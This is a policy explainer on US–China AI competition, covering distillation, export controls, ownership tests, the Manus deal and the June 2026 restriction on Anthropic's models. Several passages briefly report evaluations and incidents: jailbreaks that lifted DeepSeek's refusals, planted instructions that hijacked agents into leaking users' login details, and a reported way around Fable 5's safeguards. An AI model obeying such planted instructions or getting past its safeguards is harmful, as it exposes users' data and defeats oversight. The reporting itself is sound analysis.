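NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, was CAISI's first comparison of safeguards. It compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In one test, the evaluators combined openly malicious requests with a common technique for getting past refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In another test, the evaluators planted instructions meant to divert an AI agent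 from its user's task. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on leading American models, and some sent out users' login details in the simulation.

The second result matters more for a company such as Airbnb, because its customers could suffer if someone hijacks an agent. The first matters less for open models, since a determined user can remove the refusals anyway. That problem comes from open weights, so American open models have it too.

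Chinese developers also differ from each other. CAISI called GLM-5.2's safeguards "mixed" because the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models but seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese models. Political bias can depend on the language of the question. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese and 7% when it asked in English.

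### How distillation works

Developers often distil their own models, collecting a strong model's answers to many questions and training a cheaper one to imitate them. DeepSeek did this openly, using R1's answers to improve small models from Alibaba and Meta. American officials object to distillation without the owner's permission, especially through false accounts or hidden connections. The House committees investigating Chinese AI also distinguish between authorised and unauthorised distillation, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*.

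OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of stealing from American laboratories on an "industrial scale". In a letter to Airbnb that month, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) also alleged large-scale theft.

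In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

Most of the published evidence consists of summaries by companies that compete with the accused developers, and outsiders can't inspect the logs behind them. The numbers are specific enough to make large-scale querying credible, but they don't measure how much of a Chinese model's ability came from it. Measuring that would require the Chinese developers' training data, or an experiment that trains the same model with and without the copied answers.

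Chinese replies have mostly been political. The Chinese embassy in Washington says that Beijing opposes "politicizing trade and tech issues", according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times. DeepSeek was more specific in 2025, when it told reviewers of its R1 paper at the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but that V3's training data came from the web and could have included text written by other models. That answer doesn't address the accounts that Anthropic described the next year.

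### What distillation can transfer

Distillation can't replace the main training run. Even at 10,000 tokens each, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would total 160 billion tokens, about 1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. The exchanges are more useful after the main run, when the model already has broad knowledge and a modest number of good examples can help a lot in teaching it to reason through a problem, use software tools or write code in a certain style.

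The student model doesn't receive the original's weights, and its developer doesn't get the chips, staff or methods used to build the original. The student learns best the subjects its developer asked the original about. It doesn't automatically inherit safeguards, because the developer can leave refusals out of the training examples, and the original's answers don't include the filters on its owner's servers. A company that only imitates should also find it hard to take the lead, though it can add its own research.

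The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak cyber results. This would make sense if American models refuse most requests for advanced exploits and so provide few examples to copy. But Moonshot also had less compute than its American competitors, which could also explain the results, and the tests can't distinguish between the two explanations.

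OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to detect these campaigns, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. They can close suspicious accounts and require more proof of identity, but the outputs of any commercially useful model will still be worth copying.

### What Washington has done

On 24 July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and remove them from their systems, though it didn't publish the order until October. The order also covers tools that other companies developed with DeepSeek's models (IBTimes UK, *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems*, 2026). It exempts national security systems, which have separate rules, and agencies can apply for exceptions.

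DHS argued that DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the state can demand it. That is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's app, but it doesn't apply to a copy of V4 on an American server with no connection to China. DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware, but the evidence it cited concerned flaws in the iPhone app.

The administration is considering whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters about the plan, which the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed, but it was unclear whether the plan had much support. Critics quoted by Global Times said it would put political pressure on companies to buy more expensive American models. The disclosure might also give customers information they want, although they wouldn't learn from it who runs the model or where their data goes.

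On 20 November the two House committees published the results of their seven-month investigation. They proposed banning Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also proposed a standard list of the AI components inside each product. According to Yeni Safak, the report did not establish that Airbnb, Cursor or DoorDash had suffered a cyberattack or leaked sensitive data because of a Chinese model. Uren calls the report's treatment of the security risks "a bit handwavy", since any AI system may have faults that tests miss. Political pressure is already having some effect. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

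The committees also want the government to support American open models with public computing power and lawful access to frontier models for training. Uren considers this more promising than restrictions. American companies already offer some open models, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron, but the committees found none that matched the Chinese models on both price and performance.

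Tougher penalties remain proposals. A bill from Representative Bill Huizenga would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models, and consider adding them to the Entity List or imposing financial sanctions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions were possible. By mid-November officials had not punished any Chinese developer for distillation. An analyst quoted in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* said banning the models outright would be harder, because the weights are freely available online and US courts might treat publishing them as protected speech.

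### A user in a third country

Suppose a hospital group in Kenya downloads Kimi K3 from a Chinese website and runs it on servers in Nairobi.

| US measure | Status in November 2026 | Who must act | Effect in Nairobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of DeepSeek | In force | US civilian agencies | None |
| Website disclosure | Under discussion | Companies in the United States | None |
| Ban on all Chinese models in federal systems | Recommended | US agencies and contractors | None |
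| Entity List | Proposed | Suppliers of controlled goods to Moonshot | Later versions might arrive late |
| Financial sanctions | Proposed | Americans, and perhaps foreign companies, that deal with Moonshot | Possible loss of paid services; the downloaded copy still works |

The Entity List restricts what Moonshot can buy, so it would not stop others from downloading Moonshot's free models. A listing could slow its next model by making chips harder to get. Sanctions could go further if Washington threatened foreign banks and companies that did business with Moonshot, or if American websites had to remove its models. Even then, the hospital group could keep its copy and get others from Chinese sites. The relevant sanctions law also exempts some kinds of information, and it is unclear whether model weights would qualify.

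None of these measures reliably reaches the Kenyan user. Kenya could regulate the hospital group, and the US government could pressure the company hosting the model if it were American. Otherwise, the United States would have to offer something the hospital preferred to Kimi.

### The case for open release

With open weights, that hospital group could keep patients' records in the country, adapt the model to local languages and avoid paying for every request. A foreign company couldn't change the model or cut off access. For a country that can't afford to train a frontier model, downloading one may be the only way to have some independence from the companies that can, although the country still needs hardware to run it.

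Outside researchers can also examine an open model directly, and UK AISI says some of its safety research requires access to weights. This scrutiny is only partial, because the weights don't reveal the developer's training data or methods. Open models also benefit customers by increasing competition, since American developers have a reason to lower their prices if customers can switch to a cheap open model.

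Supporters also argue that openness helps defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a defence that works once can protect many others. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that a hospital can't change its methods within a week, as a criminal gang can. In one result on Epoch AI's list, which supports his argument, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 each.

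Open models lag the best closed ones by four to eight months, which gives defenders with access to the closed models time to find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A company that updates its software automatically may manage this, but many hospitals and local governments won't. The case for open release is therefore strong for most models and weaker for those that greatly increase what an attacker can do. A developer could test for such abilities first and delay publication, but neither the Chinese filing system nor the American voluntary review reliably requires this. The White House review reportedly doesn't cover open models.

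China might restrict releases for its own reasons. CNBC reported in July 2026 that the Chinese government was considering limits on overseas access to the country's leading models, according to Outlook India. This evidence is weak, and official statements suggest the opposite. The foreign ministry says that China encourages open source, and an action plan from that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai called for more sharing. Companies may also stop publishing their models' weights without being ordered to. Alibaba already sells access to Qwen3-Max without publishing its weights, and other developers may do the same once their best models are worth more as paid services. A Chinese restriction would apply only to future models, so foreign users could keep running and improving the ones they already have.

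## 2025 and 2026: companies that change country, and tests of ownership

A company that wants to leave China has to take its founders, staff and owners with it, whereas an open-weight model can be downloaded from abroad. In April 2026 China ordered Meta to give up Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from Beijing to Singapore before Meta bought it for about $2 billion. The United States and Anthropic already had their own rules for companies with Chinese roots. These rules define nationality differently, so the same company can count as Chinese under one set and Singaporean under another.

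### From Beijing to Singapore and back out of Meta

Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that can browse the web, write code and use other software to complete a task with little supervision. The company hadn't trained a frontier model. Ji Yichao, its chief scientist, said at the time that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

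In May 2025 the Silicon Valley venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus. The company then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved its headquarters to Singapore, AsiaOne reported. Its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million by December. On 29 December Meta announced it was buying Manus, and said the company would leave China entirely and have no Chinese owners.

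China's commerce ministry began examining the sale in January 2026. In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned Ji and the chief executive, Xiao Hong, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they couldn't leave the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. The Financial Times also reported that China's National Security Commission, which President Xi Jinping leads, had called the sale a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out the country's technology base (The Decoder's *Beijing brands Meta's Manus acquisition as "conspiratorial"*).

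On 27 April the NDRC announced a ban on foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to withdraw the deal. Meta maintained that the purchase was legal but began separating the companies. From the start of June it kept Manus staff out of its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). On 11 August Manus told users that it would soon be independent again and would delete some data created since the purchase. Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* reported that Manus formally resumed independent operations on 1 September, with its founders still in charge.

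Some of the transfer is probably permanent, because Meta can return shares and delete code but its engineers will remember what they learned. Manus employees had moved into Meta's offices, and about five months passed before Meta closed its systems to them. Neither company has said publicly how much the engineers learned.

### China's legal grounds

In January the commerce ministry had mentioned laws on export control, technology trade and overseas investment. The April decision came instead from the office that reviews foreign investment for risks to national security. Under rules from 2021, this office can ban a foreign investment in China or, if the deal has already closed, order the parties to undo it. In its short announcement, the NDRC cited "laws and regulations" without explaining the danger. The state broadcaster CCTV was more direct and condemned "washing-style" overseas expansion,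 in which a Chinese company takes on a foreign identity to get around the rules.

The review covers investment in China, so what Manus still had there matters, but accounts differ. AsiaOne reported that the company had closed its Chinese offices, while Thubron's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion Manus deal over national security concerns* reported that engineering and research continued in Beijing and Wuhan after the headquarters moved. An affiliate, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, was still on the Chinese company register in March 2026. A review was an ordinary use of the law if Manus still had a working laboratory in China, because Meta had then indirectly bought a Chinese business. But if only a registered name was left, the Chinese government was claiming authority over technology because of where engineers had first developed it.

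China's export controls cover that second situation more directly. The government keeps a list of technologies that companies need a licence to send abroad. In 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, it added several AI technologies to the list, including recommendation algorithms. Sending listed technology from a Beijing office to a Singapore office counts as an export even if both belong to the same company. To use this law against Manus, officials would have had to show that its agent technology was on the list and explain why they didn't object when the company moved in 2025. AsiaOne suggests that the officials had underestimated the company's value.

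### What hold China had

China couldn't directly order a company registered in Singapore to cancel a sale. AsiaOne also said Beijing had limited leverage over Meta, because Facebook and Instagram don't operate in China. That probably understates Meta's exposure to China, since Chinese advertisers brought the company about $18 billion in revenue in 2024.

The founders were easier to reach. They lived in Singapore, but after travelling to Beijing for the March meeting they couldn't go home. Manus also had Chinese shareholders from its early years, including Tencent, which depends on Chinese regulators for much of its business. According to the Financial Times, some Chinese investors were discussing how to undo the deal before the official order. It isn't known which of these pressures persuaded Meta, but they show that a company that moves abroad can still be pressured by its original country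 through its people and owners.

### The headquarters test for chips

The US controls of October 2022 on AI chips depended mainly on where the chips were going, so a Chinese company could buy them through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS closed that gap with the headquarters test, published in October 2023. From 17 November that year, sellers needed a licence to supply AI chips to a company headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, or to its subsidiaries anywhere.

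BIS later created some confusion about whether the test was still in force by moving it into the AI Diffusion Rule and then deciding not to enforce that rule. A seller could easily have concluded that Chinese subsidiaries abroad were free to buy again. The confusion lasted until 31 May 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) made clear that the older requirement still applied. BIS allowed legitimate data centres to keep using chips they already had until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

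The test left Chinese companies free to rent chips abroad until the November 2026 rule extended it to data centres' customers.

### The 50% affiliates rule

A different rule covers companies owned by organisations on the Entity List. The list had about 3,400 names in September 2025, roughly 1,100 of them Chinese, according to The Sun's *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*. Until 29 September, a legally separate subsidiary that wasn't on the list could usually buy what its parent couldn't. BIS then extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations own at least 50%.

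The National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains how ownership stakes are counted. Stakes held by different listed companies are added together, so the rule covers a business if one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 20%. It also counts stakes held through intermediate companies. But a listed company that owns 49% and controls the board doesn't trigger the rule, and American companies are exempt whoever owns them. Exporters can no longer rely on looking up a customer's name on the list. If they know that a listed company owns part of a customer but can't find out how much, they have to resolve how much it owns, get a licence or find an exception before they ship.

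Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the rule closed loopholes that had undermined national security. The data company Kharon expected it to affect thousands of subsidiaries, including hundreds in the EU and the UK. China's commerce ministry called the rule "extremely egregious". A trade lawyer told Reuters that listed companies might restructure to avoid it, and an owner with exactly half of a company could do so by selling 1%.

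The United States suspended the rule in November 2025, after only six weeks in force, and China suspended new export controls on rare earths in return. BIS has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, when the two countries' trade truce ends (Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026)). The rule will return then unless BIS acts again. The suspension doesn't prove that the loophole was unimportant, because American industry and weapons makers also need rare earths. But exporters and Chinese companies have reason to treat the rule as a bargaining position that could change at short notice.

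### American money and American models

The US Treasury has restricted American investment in Chinese AI since 2 January 2025. Under its rules, a company counts as Chinese if it is incorporated in China, has its headquarters or main place of business there, or if Chinese citizens, companies or government bodies together own at least half of it. The rules can also cover a foreign company that depends on a Chinese business for most of its revenue or spending.

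The rules for an American fund then depend on the AI system the company is developing. The fund can't invest in a Chinese company that develops a model using more than 10^25 FLOP, or one meant for military or mass-surveillance use. For other models above 10^23 FLOP, it may invest but must notify the Treasury. In December 2025 Congress put these limits into a statute and gave the Treasury 450 days to write new regulations.

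China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) claims that moving to Singapore let Manus get around these limits. That is doubtful for Benchmark's investment, which came before the move. Moving also wouldn't have helped a company that Chinese citizens still mostly owned. Benchmark's lawyers reportedly argued instead that Manus built its product on other companies' models and didn't develop its own. The Treasury asked Benchmark about the deal in 2025 but announced no penalty.

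Private companies can impose ownership tests too. Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies under Chinese control elsewhere. The ban covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its products. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to develop competing models through distillation. No government required this policy, and Anthropic can change it at any time.

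### One company under every test

Suppose two engineers found a company in Beijing, put it under a Cayman Islands parent company and move the head office to Singapore. The engineers are Chinese citizens living in Singapore, and they own 45% of the parent's shares. American venture funds own 30%, and a Beijing software company on the Entity List owns the other 25%. The company trains a model with about as much compute as DeepSeek's V3 (3.3 × 10^24 FLOP) and sells access to it in Europe.

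| What the company wants | Who decides | What matters | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for a data centre in Germany | The seller, then BIS | Headquarters of the company and its ultimate parent | No licence, if its managers really work in Singapore |
| Chips for a data centre in Singapore | BIS | Destination as well as headquarters, since November 2026 | Licence required unless an exemption applies |
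| Any controlled American goods, if the affiliates rule returns | The seller, then BIS | Share owned by listed organisations | Rule doesn't apply, at 25% |
| More American investment | The fund, then the Treasury | Share owned by Chinese people and companies | Allowed with notice, because the company is 70% Chinese |
| Access to Claude | Anthropic | Corporate ownership and control from China | Probably allowed, but Anthropic may refuse |
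| A sale to an American buyer | China's investment review office | Ties to China and where the technology began | China may try to block it |
| Customers in Germany | The EU's AI Office | Whether the model is on the EU market | Allowed, with the AI Act's basic duties |

The Treasury therefore treats the company as Chinese, while BIS probably treats it as Singaporean. A small change can alter how one government classifies the company without affecting the other classifications. If the founders became Singapore citizens, they would have to give up their Chinese nationality, and the Treasury would count only the software company's 25% as Chinese. American funds could then invest without notifying anyone, as long as most of the business was no longer in China. Beijing could still point out that the technology came from China.

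If the software company increased its stake to exactly 50%, the affiliates rule would apply once it was back in force, but Anthropic's limit would not, because it covers only stakes of more than 50%. If the company trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, American law would no longer let American funds invest in it, and EU law would require it to test the model and reduce serious risks.

A chip seller or an investor often makes the first decision, because US law holds them responsible for mistakes. They may turn the company away to avoid the cost of finding out who owns it. Singapore, where the company has its head office, makes none of the decisions in the table.

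### How founders and investors have responded

Before China blocked the Manus deal, many Chinese founders saw Singapore as a way to reach American capital, models and customers. "This road is over," Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group said in The Straits Times' *What China’s blocking of Manus deal means for its AI start-ups*. Tan Yinglan, who runs the Singapore investment firm Insignia Ventures Partners, said the order had slowed cross-border investment and that investors would look harder at political risk.

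Others think Manus was an unusual case. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong called it an "extreme outlier", since most Chinese AI companies that expand abroad open a second headquarters or an international subsidiary without trying to erase their origins. Dai Menghao, a Shanghai lawyer who advises such companies, didn't expect China to stop them from setting up in Singapore. He said they would have to consider both governments' concerns, because a company of Chinese origin could never fully cut its ties.

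Founders who want American money may now leave China sooner. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expects more of them to go before incorporating there. "If they don't leave China in time, they might never leave," he said. People in the industry made these predictions within days of the order, and there is no count yet of how many founders have left.

China has also tried to control money and travel at companies that stay in the country. In April 2026, officials were reportedly telling ByteDance, Moonshot and StepFun not to accept American investment without approval, according to Thubron. If so, Chinese developers need Beijing's permission for investments that Washington may also prohibit. The Wall Street Journal had reported a year earlier that officials were advising leading AI researchers and founders not to visit the United States, and DeepSeek reportedly kept some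 employees' passports. Officials give many of these instructions privately, so founders can't look up what is allowed. In public, the commerce ministry says it supports companies that work across borders as long as they follow Chinese law.

### Do these rules make AI safer?

Supporters of origin rules have a strong practical argument that a company can escape a restriction based only on its address by opening an office in another country. Headquarters and ownership tests make this harder. They matter most for chips, because there are few sellers and a large order is hard to disguise as a small one. They work less well for access to models. Anthropic reported fraudulent accounts five months after it tightened its policy, which suggests that ownership rules don't stop customers who lie about who they are.

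Critics can reply that the rules control who gets the technology but do little about what it does. Of the American tests, only the investment limits depend on the model, and a developer can't satisfy them by making its model safer. China's order had the same gap, because Manus went back to the same founders with the same product and the published decision didn't require testing or incident reports. As an independent company in Singapore, Manus has no general AI duties there.

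The rules may even increase the number of developers with weak oversight. A founder who starts in Beijing and offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to file a security assessment, but a founder who starts in Singapore to avoid Beijing's investment controls, and has no Chinese users, does not have to file one.

Chinese developers also have less access to capital. American AI start-ups raised nearly $270 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than 13 times as much as Chinese ones, according to KPMG figures cited by AsiaOne. Investment restrictions can't explain all of this difference, because American developers also have larger businesses and more chips. A Chinese developer with less money may train fewer models, which supporters of the American limits would count as a success. It may also spend less on safety, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

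The evidence so far favours the supporters on export control and the critics on safety. Governments could do more about safety without giving up the origin tests. For example, BIS could license chips for a Singapore company with Chinese owners on condition that it lets outside experts test its models and reports serious incidents.

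## June 2026: an export control on a model

Before June 2026, the US government had used export controls to limit who could buy AI chips but had never enforced one on a finished model. On 12 June it barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for every customer. The government lifted the order 18 days later.

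### From release to recall and back

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the order in a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the company needed a licence to send either model abroad or supply it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not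 Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane.

The government was concerned that users could bypass the safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from helping with certain cyber tasks. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, had reported a way to do this.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Customers in general | Glasswing partners |
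| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Organisations on a government list, with their foreign staff |
| 1 July | Customers in general | A set of US organisations, with other partners to follow |

The 26 June letter also let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. Lutnick could change the list of approved organisations at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

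On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The detailed terms aren't public, and the letter sets no criteria for a new order and offers no right of appeal. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless coding requests more often.

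Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Four weeks earlier, the president's executive order on AI had ruled out mandatory licensing of models.

### How using a model could count as an export

When a customer in Lyon sends Fable 5 a question, a server sends back an answer. The weights stay on the server, so it isn't obvious that anything has been exported. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a company exports an item when it sends the item out of the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

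This is why the order covered Anthropic's own staff. If an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco handles a controlled model's weights, the law can treat that as exporting the weights to India. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) warned that such a control could exclude some researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) claims that a ban on foreign nationals excludes most engineers at American AI companies, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading ones are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers may be citizens or permanent residents.

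Ordinary customers never see the weights, so the government needed another argument for restricting their access to the model. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests that it could treat some of the model's answers as exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify. But this argument would cover only certain answers, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves.

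The government would therefore have to argue that letting someone use a model releases the technology in it, which is hard to reconcile with its own rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.15* (2016), a release must reveal technology or source code to a foreign person, for example through inspection or conversation. Harvard Law Review adds that BIS decided in 2016 that potential access was not a release, and that it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the controls. The deemed-export rule also exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Fable 5 users don't receive even the object code.

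The government could reply that access is similar to a release because it allows distillation, as Anthropic's own complaints about Chinese developers suggest. But object code is exempt despite a similar risk. Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, although the order applied to foreigners from every country. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked what evidence the government had of a military intelligence risk, and whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice process for controlling an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

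Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one for this kind of letter (S&P Global, 2026). The departments that can review an application to sell chips abroad therefore had no formal role in an order that took a model away from customers worldwide. Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted it.

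### Why everyone lost access

An AI provider usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, but none of these proves citizenship. Anthropic could have blocked connections from abroad, but the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. The provider can't use these details to tell a French engineer on a work visa in Ohio from an American colleague.

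To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to check each person's passport or residence papers before they used the model. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people and had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Chip sellers have an easier job, because they can spend weeks investigating a few large buyers.

Checks are even harder when a firm reaches the model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Suppose a company in Ohio sells a tool that uses Fable 5 to look for errors in its clients' software. Anthropic has one customer, but the people using the tool include the company's Indian engineers and its clients' employees in Germany. If Anthropic had restored access for Americans only, the Ohio company would have had to find out who was making each request.

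National Law Review advised firms to look for indirect connections too, such as automated agents, cloud services that pass on requests, and software that switches to the newest model by default. It also suggested keeping records of when access ended and which model replaced it.

Anthropic's shutdown spared the Ohio company this work but left its tool without a model. Claude Opus 4.8 was still available, but the company might have needed to repeat its tests or check its promises to clients before switching. Spencer Fane recommends that contracts specify how quickly a provider must move customers to another model and who pays for the disruption.

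The 26 June letter avoided individual nationality checks by approving organisations by name, along with their foreign employees. That can work for a limited group of cybersecurity teams, but not for a product that anyone can buy.

### The dispute over the evidence

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Anthropic argued that no developer can make perfect safeguards today, so applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. In later tests, it found that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws described in the reported findings. If that is right, the order denied attackers little that they couldn't get from other models.

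David Sacks, who had left the White House by then, described a more serious weakness. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible but the facts unclear.

Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The letter supports Anthropic's position, although Anthropic itself ran the comparison with other models. A government could also reasonably worry that someone who had found a small gap in the safeguards would find a larger one. Kessler said the order was based on an official evaluation of the risks. When members of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessing models was CAISI's job. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and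 agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Some supporters of stricter AI oversight also opposed the order. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argued that the order hadn't improved safety and that the administration had chosen its least accountable tool. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with a transparent process and technical standards.

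Anthropic is working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others to draft a scale for rating ways around safeguards. Ratings would depend on how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. Officials could use such a scale to explain when they would intervene. But the companies writing it would benefit from lenient ratings, so the government would need to check the ratings independently.

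### Staged access at home and abroad

A developer can also limit dangerous capabilities by choosing who gets them first. Anthropic sold the version with more safeguards widely and gave the less restricted one to selected defenders. Similarly, in September 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

Both companies let the UK's AI Security Institute test their models before release. The institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards and examined Astra with the model's cyber filters switched off. Project Glasswing also has foreign partners, which Anthropic's June statements don't name. These partners waited longer than some American organisations to regain access to Mythos 5. On 30 June, when the licence requirement had ended, Anthropic was still coordinating their access with the US government.

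Developers may also stage access at a government's request. In June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to partners that the administration had approved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had requested this (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). OpenAI warned against making such oversight the long-term default (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026).

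Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary review process. A foreign bank that wants early access to a powerful model may therefore need approval from the US government as well as the developer, even when no licence is required.

### Reactions abroad

Because Anthropic already excluded Chinese customers, most of the lawful foreign users who lost access to Fable 5 were in countries that the US didn't treat as adversaries. According to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026), the EU's Henna Virkkunen said Europe was not a security risk, much the same answer she had given to the chip quotas in 2025. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access, according to Fortune (2026).

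G7 leaders met in France days after the order. President Emmanuel Macron warned that American companies would suffer too if Washington could switch off their models at any moment. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said democracies needed access to advanced AI to protect their critical infrastructure. The Ukrainian broadcaster Channel 24, citing TechCrunch and the Financial Times, reported that summit participants discussed guaranteeing "trusted partners" access to American models even during future restrictions.

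Others called for more national AI capacity. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal, and proposed greater European autonomy. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, argued that relying on a few technology giants endangered democratic countries, though his company would gain if customers agreed.

Building a European competitor would be difficult. Fortune cites high energy costs and a shortage of capital, and says models from France's Mistral lag behind American ones. Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7* puts Mistral's reported valuation at about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's.

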